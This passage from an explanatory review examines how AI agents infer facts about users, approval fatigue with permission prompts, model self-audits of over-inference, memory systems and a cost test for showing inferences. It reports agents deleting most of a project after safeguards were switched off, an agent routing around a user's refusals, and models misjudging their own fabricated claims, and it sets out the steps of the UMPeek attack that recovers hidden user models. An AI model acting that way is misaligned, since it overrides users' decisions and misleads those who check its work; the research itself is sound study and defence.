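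But the count includes only claims that appeared in a response. An agent can make many guesses before it replies "Booked". A programming agent may take hundreds of steps in one session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. If an agent took 200 steps and made one guess about its user in every ten, the user would have 20 guesses to judge. At 12 seconds each, that is four minutes of checking for a task they delegated to save time. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that permission requests defeat the point of being faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

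### Problems that faster reading wouldn't solve

Many transient inferences take effect before the user can judge them. The Lisbon assistant guesses that "near the venue" means a 15-minute walk, filters the hotels and moves on in less time than the user needs to read the guess. If the assistant keeps working, a correction helps only if it repeats the search, but if it waits for an answer, it has to stop and ask about every such guess.

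People already have this difficulty when they try to follow an agent's reasoning as it works. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* said the reasoning had once disappeared when the final answer arrived. Another, whose agent divides its work among several others running at the same time, said you can't really perceive what those agents are doing.

Trivial items also hide important ones. A full list for the Lisbon trip might include the assumptions that the user prefers a high floor, reads English, wants a quiet room, is travelling for work and would like a late checkout. Whether the trip is for work decides who pays, but that item looks no different from the rest. As the list gets longer, any particular item is less likely to matter, so users have good reason to read each one less carefully.

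In the survey that followed the interviews, 42.1% of practitioners said they sometimes cut short or skip reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, and 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. A record takes none of the user's attention until something goes wrong and they need to search it, so an agent could log its transient inferences without showing them at the time.

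### The evidence for approval fatigue

Most of the evidence on approval fatigue comes from permission prompts, the requests an agent makes before it runs a command, changes a file or spends money. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 commercial and open-source agent systems and found that 15 asked for approval this way. They estimate that a single programming task can trigger dozens of requests.

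Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These high rates don't prove that people are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 were harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which shows that they don't approve everything an agent puts in front of them. The comparison isn't exact, since a user may reject a plan just to change a detail.

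Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice a bad request. It hired 1,053 professional testers to work on programming tasks in an environment built for the study. In each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

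A user shown 13 claims per reply would pass 50 claims during the fourth reply, which matters if people read claims about themselves the way they read these requests.

These results come from Anthropic, which used them to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check as the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had seen 50 requests may have differed from the others in ways besides tiredness. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Some may have arrived with the habit of clicking "yes", and others may not have understood what the command did.

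Some people stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had turned permission checks off or told Claude Code not to ask again about at least one kind of command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. This can lead to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the rest described attacks that researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses that could lead to harm. The way users reviewed requests contributed to the problems in 105 reports, and in 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking.

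In one case, a user of the programming tool Cursor switched off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The protection stayed off after that job, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. People post about disasters more often than about uneventful sessions, so we can't use such reports to estimate how often automatic approval causes harm. They do show that a system that asks for approval too often can end up with no review at all.

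Practitioners' own accounts are similar. *Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 people in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 20.6% said they approve requests by default, and just under half said they read requests carefully. People tend to describe their own habits generously, so they may be less careful than these figures suggest.

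In the same survey, however, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so for requests they didn't expect. People seem to save their attention for requests that look risky. This is a sensible way to handle a long queue if the risky requests look risky, but a request like "Book Hotel A, 140 euros" can be risky without looking it.

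Yan's experiment is the best counterevidence. Participants who decided on each action themselves saw the most requests, yet they blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions, more than the groups that relied on automated review or their own rules. There is no sign that 18 requests wore people out, although a session of about 11 minutes can't show what happens after months.

Participants also seem to have read what they approved. In the group with individual approval, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. That group still allowed about 40% of the excessive actions overall. People who wrote rules approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that their rules sent back to them. The experiment can't explain why, but writing a rule may have made people feel that they had already dealt with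 the risk. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling is a poor guide to whether review is protecting a user.

One remedy is to run the agent in a sandbox so that it asks less often. A sandbox is a closed area where the agent can freely use chosen folders and approved internet addresses, but must ask before going outside them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

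Removing the same share of claims about the user would leave about two of the 13 per reply, which would take about 25 seconds to review. But software can enforce the boundary of a folder, whereas no similar boundary separates "wants a quiet room" from "is travelling for work", so a person or a program has to judge which of them matters.

### What an approval tells the agent

When a user clicks "approve", the agent observes the click but only infers that the user wants the same thing next time, and that inference is often weak. The agent's record looks the same whether the user read the request and agreed or was just in a hurry. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* described having three hours to deliver something and deciding not to read anything.

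A simple model shows how little an approval can be worth. Suppose that a share w of an agent's inferences are wrong, and that the user reads a share r of the requests to confirm them. When the user reads a request, they accept a correct inference and reject a wrong one. When they don't read it, they accept it regardless. The chance that an approved inference is wrong is then

w(1 − r) / [w(1 − r) + (1 − w)]

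If 20% of the inferences are wrong and the user reads half the requests, an approval lowers the chance of error from 20% to 11%. If the user reads only 13.6% of the requests, matching the share of Anthropic's testers who refused the dangerous command, the chance falls to 18%, so the agent has interrupted the user and learned almost nothing.

More approvals of the same inference may not help. If the user decided afresh each time whether to read the request, ten approvals would reduce the chance of error to between 5% and 6%. But someone who has stopped reading a familiar request probably skips it every time. If so, ten approvals provide no more evidence than one, and the chance of error is still 18%. An agent that treated them as ten separate confirmations would be much too confident.

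Even a careful approval may not apply to the next case. The Lisbon user might approve the company card for three conferences in a row and then ask for a hotel for a weekend with friends. Anthropic's automated check has trouble with the same distinction. In a test Anthropic describes, an early version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as permission. Sometimes this was an earlier approval of a similar action, and Anthropic comments that "one approval isn't a pattern". Even repeated approvals may not establish a pattern if the user gave them without reading.

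An agent that learns when to ask, as Muse does, can reinforce these errors. A tired user approves everything, so the agent stops asking. The user then has nothing to refuse, and the agent's record contains only approvals.

A system that makes users approve every lasting inference might label the accepted ones "confirmed by the user". For example, an assistant might wrongly guess from two food orders that a user is vegetarian, and the user might approve the guess without reading it. The assistant would then give the error more weight than before, and might discount a steak order the next month as evidence against it. So if users review carelessly and the agent treats their approvals as reliable, its user model can end up less reliable than if nobody had reviewed it.

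*Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that a system shouldn't treat repeated clicks on "allow" as sufficient evidence that the user wants it to make the same decision in future. Yan suggests that the system could instead look for a pattern in the clicks and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient. The Lisbon assistant could ask, "Use the company card whenever the trip is for a conference in your work calendar?" The user would have a reason to read this, since it is unusual and would replace many later requests. Yan didn't test the idea. Most participants avoided fixed rules when they had to write them in advance, but they might be more willing to use them after seeing several real cases.

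Edits and refusals are better evidence of attention than approvals. Someone who changes "vegetarian" to "vegetarian at lunch" must have read the entry. Someone who refuses was probably paying attention too, since inattentive people usually click "yes", but the meaning of a refusal can be unclear. One practitioner refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Similarly, a user who rejects "separated from partner" may mean that it's false or just that it's unwelcome.

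### Do people read inferences the way they read permission requests?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns permission prompts, and most of it comes from programmers. People may do better with inferences about themselves. Judging a command takes technical knowledge and some thought about what it might do, while most people know at once whether they are vegetarian. Claims about oneself are also more interesting than shell commands, and participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues were mostly curious about the inferences made about them. A false statement about one's own life may also be easier to notice than one dangerous command among dozens.

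But those participants saw only a dozen or so inferences each, many of them chosen because they stood out. People may no longer be curious by the hundredth entry about preferred meeting times, and they probably wouldn't be curious about most transient inferences, such as an agent taking "near" to mean a 15-minute walk. They may also have less reason to be careful. A dangerous command could do specific damage, while a wrong entry in a user model might never cause any trouble, or might cause it months later without anyone tracing it back to the entry.

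Yan's study comes closest to a personal agent's situation because it involved ordinary people and everyday tasks. It suggests that people can pay attention to a short series of clear requests. But those requests were about actions rather than assumptions, and participants knew no real money or messages were at stake. A better test would have people use an agent for several weeks, plant some false inferences among the true ones, and vary how many the agent shows each day. The share of false inferences people reject at each daily number would show how many they can review properly.

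It would also help to know how often people look at their user models unprompted. The Sydney trial of Tutor is too small and old to be much of a guide to today's assistants. Companies could measure this by counting in their logs how many users open the memory page and how many of those change something. An editable summary protects few people if few open it. If many open it and change nothing, they may be satisfied or just skimming, so the company would still need to test whether they notice planted errors.

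The case against asking users to approve every lasting inference depends on approval fatigue. Someone who gets two such requests a week might read both properly, and someone who gets 50 a day almost certainly won't, but we can't tell from studies of permission prompts where in between people stop reading. This uncertainty doesn't affect the case against showing every transient inference, which would take too long and come too late even if users read each one with full attention.

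## Whether an agent can identify its own doubtful assumptions

If users can't review everything, the agent usually chooses what they see, whether it is writing a summary, deciding what to ask or listing the assumptions behind a payment. Having users review every lasting inference avoids most of this selection, but the agent still has to separate its inferences from what the user said.

### How often models go beyond the evidence

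MirageBench, which Sun and colleagues published in August 2026, tests this directly. It has 150 invented users, each with a profile of 15 attributes such as occupation, diet and living situation. The model sees only three remarks by each user, which typically reveal a job and a hobby or two. A third of the users fit common stereotypes, a third defy them (such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts weights competitively), and a third do neither.

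Each of the 12 models then carried out six tasks for every user. It wrote a dating profile and a letter of recommendation, planned a weekend in an unfamiliar city, chose a $100 birthday present, described the user's home and suggested what stressed them most. A separate judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted every claim about the user from the responses and put each into one of four classes.

One invented user, Alex, mentions working as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, loving going rock climbing last weekend and having a cat that knocked over the morning coffee. "Alex enjoys rock climbing" is grounded, because it restates a remark. "Alex lives in or near Seattle" would be reasonable, because it is one common-sense step from the job's location. The paper's own example of a reasonable claim is that another person, who was still watching anime at 4 am, might be a night owl. "Alex's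 apartment is modern and functional" is a stereotype, because it relies on assumptions about software engineers. "Alex wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure" is fabricated, because none of the remarks is about relationships. Stereotyped and fabricated claims together count as over-inference.

The judge based these classes on the three remarks and ignored whether the claim was true. Even if Alex has a modern apartment, the claim about it is still over-inference. The results therefore measure how often a model asserts something without support, not how often it is wrong. An agent would need to detect unsupported claims of its own, since it can't look up the truth either.

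On average, the models over-inferred in 41.6% of their claims, with rates from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Fabricated claims were about three times as common as stereotyped ones. Models over-inferred more about users who fitted stereotypes (44.8%) than about those who defied them (37.0%). Unsupported guesses about a typical person are more likely to be right by luck, so these users may be less likely to notice that the model is guessing.

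To check the judge, a person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing its answers. The person and the judge agreed on whether a claim was over-inference 95% of the time, and on its exact class 90% of the time. Only one person labelled the claims, so we don't know how often two people would agree. Sun and colleagues also didn't repeat the work with a second judge, which would have been useful because Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the second-lowest rate, is from the same family as the judge.

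The judge also counted a claim as over-inference when the task required invented details. A letter of recommendation has to mention achievements, and three casual remarks about work and pets don't supply any. Such remarks don't provide enough detail to describe an apartment either, and 57.8% of the claims in those descriptions were over-inference. The judge didn't treat the request itself as evidence. If a user asked for a weekend itinerary, the judge counted the claim that they were planning a weekend trip as fabricated, although a real agent would have the request on record. Sun and colleagues accept that this makes the rates an upper bound for such tasks.

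The birthday present task is a better guide to everyday use, because a model can choose a present from the hobbies the user mentioned. It had the lowest rate of over-inference, but the model still over-inferred in 27.0% of its claims despite having little need to invent anything.

### What models report about their own guesses

After each response, Sun and colleagues asked the model to list the claims it had just made about the user and sort them into the four classes. This let them compare the model's self-audit with the judge's verdict. The table gives the results for seven of the 12 models.

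| Model | Over-inference in its self-audit | Over-inference found by the judge | AUROC of the self-audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.2% | 35.1% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% | 0.80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% | 0.81 |

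Across the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to show more of it. The rank correlation was −0.60, where 1 means that the two orderings match and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. But 12 models is a small sample, and several come from the same families. The 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. Without Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the published figures give a correlation of only about −0.33.

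Sun and colleagues suggest that the models apply the labels with different strictness. Qwen3-8B calls nearly everything reasonable, so its low figure reflects lenient labelling. A designer therefore shouldn't choose a model because it reports few guesses. The evidence is also too weak to justify choosing one because it reports many. Kimi K2.5, which reported the most, was in the middle of the judge's ranking.

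A self-audit is more useful for comparing responses from the same model. Sun and colleagues used the judge's assessments to split each model's responses into a half with more over-inference and a half with less. They then calculated the AUROC, the chance that the self-audit reports more over-inference for a random response from the worse half than for one from the better half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect audit would score 1. The 12 models scored between 0.58 and 0.83, and nine scored about 0.75 or higher.

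A designer working with one of the better models could use its self-audits to decide which responses need a closer look. The designer would have to set the threshold for that model by comparing a sample of its audits with outside judgements, since 40% in one model's audit doesn't mean the same as 40% in another's.

However, the AUROC measures how well an audit ranks whole responses, while a user needs to see individual assumptions. Sun and colleagues couldn't compare the audits with the judge's findings claim by claim, because the two often extracted different claims. GPT-5.5 listed about 34 claims per response, while the judge found 12. The audits may also have scored well partly because the model recognised the type of task. A model that always reported more guesswork for a description of a home than for a birthday present would score above 0.5 without identifying any doubtful claims. The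 Lisbon assistant might correctly report that its full itinerary contains more guesswork than its restaurant suggestion and still overlook its assumption about the company card.

Models did much better when Sun and colleagues asked them to list what they could infer from the three remarks, with a reason for each item. The judge found only 0.7–4.6% of these items incorrect. The comparison with the tasks is loose, because a model can leave doubtful items out of a list but not out of a description of someone's home. Still, the result gives designers a reason to try having the agent write down its inferences before it uses them, instead of searching a finished answer for them.

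### Confidence scores

An agent can also attach a confidence score to each inference, which would at least identify specific claims. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) prompts a model to score everything it can infer from a conversation, with at least 0.9 for explicit statements and below 0.3 for very speculative guesses. The prompt also encourages inference and calls for as many attributes as possible, so only the scores can separate good guesses from bad ones. A designer might then show the user every inference that scores below 0.6.

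Having a user review an agent's low-confidence assumptions helps only if those assumptions are more likely to be wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small case study, six models guessed writers' ages from their text. For five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher when the model was wrong. With GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok, a person reviewing the low-confidence answers would have tended to get the correct ones.

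The GUM's scores were much better in the email study by Shaikh and colleagues, but there it often only needed to report what the emails contained, while the age guesses depended on style. Good scores for one kind of inference therefore don't justify trusting scores for another. A designer would need to test an agent's scores on guesses like "this trip is for work" before using those scores to decide what the user sees.

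### Stored guesses that nobody revises

An agent has another chance to identify a doubtful inference when new evidence arrives. In a pilot by Sun and colleagues, each model talked to two invented users for eight rounds and updated a stored profile after each round. GPT-5.5's profile grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 15.5 to 104.5. The five models whose profiles grew fastest removed only 0.4–5% of their attributes per round. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4-nano removed 70–82%, but seem to have replaced much of the profile each time without correcting it.

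These counts are a rough guide at best, because they come from only two users and a prompt that favoured keeping old entries. But the prompt let models remove entries that a new message directly contradicted, and Sun and colleagues saw no model remove an inference for that reason. GPT-5.5 inferred an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it after the seventh, when the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. If a model doesn't connect a new remark with an old inference, it has no basis for marking the inference as doubtful.

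Rewriting can also make a guess look firmer. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) followed stored memories through repeated rounds of extraction and merging. With the model Gemma, 16% of memories at first misstated whether an event was planned, was uncertain or had already happened, and 78% did by the fourth round. Other settings also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase. An entry that began as "may be vegetarian" could easily end up as "is vegetarian", and an agent that reads only the later version would see no sign that it began as a guess.

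### Whether the displayed user model is the one in use

Even if an agent picks the right inferences to display, those inferences may not be the ones that affect its behaviour. An incomplete summary like ChatGPT's can omit information the agent uses. An agent can also display a fact about the user and then ignore it.

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested 16 memory systems on 1,000 preferences of invented users. They asked each system a direct question about each preference, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and in a separate session gave it a task where the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic. The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet given the whole history, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it had recalled. Systems did worst with health preferences.

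To find the cause, the researchers examined 722 failures by Mem0, a widely used memory tool. Supplying the right piece of conversation fixed 31% of them. Another 53% also required a plain statement of the preference, and the remaining 16% persisted even then. Mem0's answers were written by GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so newer systems may do better. But a user who finds "pollen allergy" in a memory summary can't conclude that the agent will take it into account.

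Behaviour is better evidence of what an agent uses. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, describe a method called UMPeek that reconstructs a user model without seeing it. They designed it as an attack by an outsider the agent deals with on the user's behalf, such as a service provider. The attacker can send only ordinary requests and can't ask what the agent has stored. The method works like this:

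1. The attacker makes a request that leaves something open, such as a restaurant recommendation with no mention of diet.
2. If the agent recommends vegetarian restaurants, the attacker forms the hypothesis that it has the user down as vegetarian.
3. The attacker repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs.
4. The attacker switches to a different task, such as arranging catering, and again leaves the diet open. Vegetarian catering supports the hypothesis, and a meat-heavy menu contradicts it.
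5. The attacker keeps only the claims that the agent's choices support and never contradict.

Li and colleagues scored the result with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of recovered claims that are correct with the share of the user model that the method recovers. Across four benchmarks and three memory systems, UMPeek scored 0.619, while the best of seven existing attacks scored 0.100. The first reply alone was almost useless, and most of the improvement came from choosing each request based on earlier answers. On a smaller balanced set, UMPeek scored 0.651, while a fixed series of about as many requests scored 0.281.

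The researchers also tested commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. For each service, they used 20 facts that they had confirmed it had retained. With at most three requests each, UMPeek averaged 0.500 and the best alternative 0.180. The study shows that a hidden user model can often be worked out from the choices it affects. But all the histories were synthetic and the tests covered only facts that the researchers already knew, so the study doesn't show that these services conceal inferences from their users.

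A user or auditor could apply the same method to an agent and compare the results with its memory page. If the Lisbon assistant kept choosing single rooms and tables for one, but its summary didn't mention the separation, the comparison would expose the omission. Nobody has tested UMPeek for this purpose. It would raise false alarms, because more than a third of the claims it produced on the balanced set didn't match the reference list. It would also miss any inference that never changed a choice during the test.

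### Editing the state that the agent uses

An alternative is to build the agent so that the model of the user it displays is always the one it uses. *Transfiver* (Park, Yoon and Lim, 2026) proposes an architecture that requires everything carried over from past interaction that can affect a later answer to sit in one stored state, which the user can inspect and edit. A hidden cache or a second copy of the conversation would break this rule.

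An auditor can test whether the saved state contains all the system's information about the user by loading it into a fresh copy and giving the original and the copy the same input. If their behaviour differs by more than chance, some of that information must be stored elsewhere. The auditor can also edit an entry in the state. This should change only the answers that depend on that entry, and undoing the edit should restore the original behaviour.

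Park and colleagues tested part of the idea on 44 records in which someone gives a piece of information and later replaces it. They either omitted the outdated entry from the text the model read for the current turn or marked it as retracted in the store. The model's input was the same either way, so its answers on that turn were equally accurate. On the next turn, the omitted entry came back in 31 of the 44 cases, while the retracted entry never did. Three small language models then gave the current information in 29–31 cases after a retraction and in 19–23 after an omission.

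The outcome follows almost directly from the set-up, because leaving an entry out of one prompt changes nothing in the store. It shows why a correction can seem to work and then fail a day later, though we can't infer from it how ChatGPT or Gemini handles an edit. It also shows that a retracted entry stays in the store, where the system can still retrieve it when someone asks about the past. The working version handles only fixed categories of information, and Park and colleagues leave free-form language, which a personal agent would need, as an open problem.

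Even a complete version would cover only what the system has stored about the user. Transfiver lets the model's general knowledge, learned in training, stay outside the editable state. If Alex deleted "has a modern apartment", the system could still make the same guess again from "software engineer", because Alex can't edit the general knowledge behind it.

### Provenance and outside checks

Because self-report is weak, a system needs ways to find doubtful inferences without relying on the agent's opinion of them. Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each stored item as stated by the user, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence. Labels assigned by the model would be another form of self-report, but ordinary software can check whether a link exists and leads to something the user said. The system could then treat any inference without such a link as a guess,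 however confident the agent is.

Some memory systems already keep the records needed to distinguish what a user said from what a model inferred. *Eywa* (2026) stores each user message unaltered and checks every fact a model extracts against the stored text. In one audit it rejected 11 of 132 candidate facts, mostly because they had too little in common with the source or contained invented details such as dates. This works for observations, but a strict comparison would reject good inferences along with bad ones. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) stores the user's exact words and the claims derived from them as different types of record, so the two aren't confused.

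Linking an assumption to its source also has limits, because the source may be out of date or support only part of the claim. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a genuine booking confirmation that remains traceable after someone has cancelled the booking. In one case that Liu and Zhao examined, a woman hoped to start a sports academy and separately described her friends as supportive. The stored memory combined these statements into the claim that she was building the academy with her friends' support, which nothing in the history established.

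Links can also make a sound inference look weak. Liu and Zhao checked 400 stored memories from two benchmarks of long conversations. The passages cited for a memory were insufficient in 42.5% of cases on one benchmark and 51% on the other. A wider search of the earlier conversation found support in about 60% of these cases, leaving between 17% and 21% of all the memories unsupported. An assistant that hides every inference with a poor citation will therefore lose many valid ones, while showing them all to the user will produce many unnecessary warnings.

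Having another model check the evidence has had mixed results so far. Liu and Zhao had three mid-sized open models decide which memories to accept. Even when given the wider history and told to check every part of a memory's meaning, the models accepted 59–89% of the unsupported memories. When the researchers made the check stricter by adding four more points to verify, all of them true, Gemma's acceptance of valid memories fell from 93% to 3%.

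The judge in MirageBench did far better, agreeing with a person on 95% of claims. It was a stronger model and had only three remarks to compare each claim with, whereas the evidence in Liu and Zhao's data was scattered over many conversations. This suggests that an outside check will work best when the agent has just drawn the inference and the relevant evidence is short, though neither study compared early checks with late ones.

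An outside check can also test whether the agent relies on an inference by running the same request with and without it and seeing whether the result changes. Li and colleagues used a similar comparison, with and without personalisation, in a defence against UMPeek. The defence reduced the attack's average score to 0.187, but also made the agent worse at personalised tasks. A comparison used only as a diagnostic wouldn't need to block anything, so its main drawback would be the extra computing.

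For the Lisbon booking, the system would look for a message or calendar entry that supports "the employer pays", then repeat the payment step without that assumption. If the system finds no support and the assistant picks a different card, the assumption is doubtful and affects the booking, even if the assistant reported no doubt. The system still can't tell whether the employer is paying, so the user would have to answer that.

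## Which inferences to show, and how prominently

An outside check can establish that an inference is poorly supported and affects a booking, but someone still has to decide whether it deserves the user's time. The test below is this reference's own synthesis of the arguments so far, and nobody has tried it on real users. Showing an inference pays when

r × p × L × n > c

- r is the chance that the user catches an error when the agent shows it.
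- p is the chance that the inference is wrong.
- L is the loss each time the agent relies on the inference and it is wrong.
- n is the number of times the agent would rely on it before the user noticed the error anyway.
- c is the cost of the user's attention.

If the agent doesn't show an inference, the user's expected loss is p × L × n. If the agent shows the inference before first using it, the user avoids a share r of that loss but incurs c. This assumes that corrections take effect and that users don't reject correct inferences.

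In the test, n reflects how persistent an inference is, and L reflects its consequences. A transient inference has an n of about 1, so it is worth showing only if L is large. The closest published rule is the value-of-information method of Dong and colleagues, which weighs a question by its effect on the current decision. The test here also counts later decisions and allows for users who don't read carefully.

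### Three of the Lisbon assumptions

The table uses invented values, with r at 0.8 and c at 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds.

| Inference | p | L (minutes) | n | r × p × L × n (minutes) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Near the venue" means a 15-minute walk | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.16 | Stay silent |
| The user is vegetarian | 0.3 | 2 | 20 | 9.6 | Show it |
| The user likes short replies | 0.3 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.036 | Stay silent |

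The assumption about walking distance affects one booking, and a mistake wastes about a minute of the user's time. A wrong meal takes two minutes to sort out, but the user might blame caterers and restaurants for 20 wrong meals before suspecting the assistant. When a reply is too short, the user notices at once and types "more", which takes three seconds. After three such replies they will probably ask the assistant for longer ones, so they don't need a notice. The assumption about the company card warrants a notice even if it is used only once, because a mistake would waste an hour.

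An agent's confidence in an inference is often a poor guide to p, the chance that the inference is wrong, but two of these three results barely depend on p. The diet is worth showing if p is even 0.6%. The short replies fail the test even if the assistant is certainly wrong about them. Only the walking distance is close, since it would pass if p rose above 25%.

The results depend more on L and n. If each follow-up took half a minute instead of three seconds, the short replies would score 0.36 and barely justify a notice. They would also justify one if the user received 200 short replies without complaining. A designer can estimate both numbers from ordinary records, such as those of how often the agent uses an entry and how long users take to correct that kind of mistake.

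The values of r and c depend on how the agent shows the inference. Suppose the user has a one-in-ten chance of opening the memory page before the 20 wrong meals are over. Listing "vegetarian" there gives an r of 0.08, saves about one minute and takes almost no time. A notice saves 9.6 minutes and takes 0.2. For the short replies, less than three seconds is at stake in total, so listing the inference on the page is enough.

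### How extra items let errors through

The test treats each inference separately, but each item an agent shows leaves the user less attention for the others. Suppose one inference in five is wrong and r falls with the number of items shown, k, according to r = 0.8 × e^(−k/20).

| Items shown | Chance of catching each error | Errors among the items | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 1 | 0.6 |
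| 20 | 29% | 4 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 7% | 10 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 20 | 0.1 |

On this curve, a user who sees 50 items catches fewer errors than one who sees 20, and a user who sees 100 catches almost none. Nobody has measured the real curve for inferences, so the peak at 20 is only illustrative. The number of errors caught falls only if extra items make people read everything less carefully. If users read the first 20 items carefully and tired only afterwards, a longer list would waste their time, but they would still catch the errors they'd have caught in a shorter one. Approval fatigue suggests that people do worse than that, because some respond to too many requests by switching review off.

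The same effect can appear with only two items. The Lisbon assistant has to stop and ask about the company card anyway, so it could add "a 15-minute walk from the venue" to that request. The extra phrase takes about two seconds to read and saves 0.16 minutes, but the card puts six minutes at risk on average. If the phrase makes the user even three percentage points less likely to notice the card, it does more harm than good. The cost c should therefore include the attention an item takes from the others.

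### What minutes leave out

Suppose the user really has separated from a partner. Then p is close to zero, and so is the product, however much the user would mind. An agent using this test would never show the inference, because the test counts only losses from errors.

Some of the harm is to the user's dignity. In the Hindustan Times article, Lucy Osler, a philosophy lecturer at the University of Exeter, describes chatbots that build a story about someone from facts and then repeat it to them as if it were fact. She warns that such stories "can box you in". An assistant could do this by treating every request as coming from a recently separated person, even if it is right about the separation.

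Showing an inference can also harm the user by revealing private information to other people. For example, a notice reading "You have separated from your partner" might appear while the user is sharing their screen in a meeting. That would harm the user more than losing the 12 seconds it takes to read the notice.

The separation also concerns the former partner, who may not have told anyone and can't see or correct what the assistant has stored. In a similar example from the newspaper, a parent asks a chatbot about ADHD symptoms in their child, and weeks later it adjusts its productivity advice to attention difficulties it has inferred in the parent. The parent could correct the inference about themselves, but the chatbot would still hold sensitive health information about the child.

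A designer could convert these harms into minutes, but would have no evidence for the numbers, which can decide whether an inference is shown. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the assistant mentions the separation to a relative. A designer who treats that harm as equal to 10,000 minutes would add 10 minutes to the expected loss and show the inference, while one who treats it as equal to 100 minutes would add 0.1 and not show it.

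### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement

A designer can instead write a fixed rule for sensitive inferences, such as "never store a conclusion about the user's health unless they ask". The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a ready-made list of special categories, including health, religion and political opinions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, has drafted a much blunter rule for teenagers, under which chatbots would have to wipe their memory between sessions.

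The main advantage of fixed rules is that users can know beforehand what the agent will do, and an auditor can check whether it does. Fixed rules also don't require the agent to judge what its user would mind, which agents are not good at. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's tests of unstated requirements, the best model passed fewer than half of the 205 scenarios. Forty-six of the scenarios concerned privacy and security. One asks an agent to forward a project's emails to a new supplier, and the agent is supposed to realise that it must first remove internal comments about pricing.

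But software still has to recognise which information a rule covers. OpenAI's policy is not to store sensitive details unless the user asks, yet Dash found special-category data in about 7% of ChatGPT's memory entries, with at least one such entry for 54% of participants.

Legal categories also miss a lot. Dash argues that they don't describe psychological entries well, such as the one about a fear of failure. A separation isn't on the GDPR's list. But the list also covers things people want an assistant to remember. A nut allergy is health information, and an assistant that refused to store it could order a dangerous meal.

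Judging each case separately avoids both problems, at least in principle. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study often accepted an inference in one context and rejected it in another. One participant divided their information into three zones: their personal life, which nobody should have access to; day-to-day tasks, which the platform could see but not use for personalisation; and professional interests and goals, which it could use. No single list of categories would suit everyone. Monteiro and colleagues suggest restricting some categories by default and letting users override the restriction.

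A fixed rule is most useful when the assistant is about to share an inference with a third party. The assistant can't take back a message to a hotel or a relative, and people were much less comfortable with outside tools using inferences about them than with the platform doing so. One participant wanted the platform to "always ask me about sharing with third party". Within the user's own conversations, mistakes are easier to correct and a strict rule would prevent more useful inferences, so there is more reason to rely on the assistant's judgement. The Lisbon assistant could use the separation to avoid suggesting a trip for two, but it would need permission to tell the hotel. The user's ability to override the rule is limited, though, because they can't consent on behalf of a former partner.

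### When a transient inference becomes persistent

The walking distance was not worth showing because the assistant would use it once. If the assistant keeps it and applies it to ten more trips, n rises to 10 and the product to 1.6 minutes, well above the cost of a notice. An agent therefore has to detect when a transient inference has outlived its task. Software can look for four signs:

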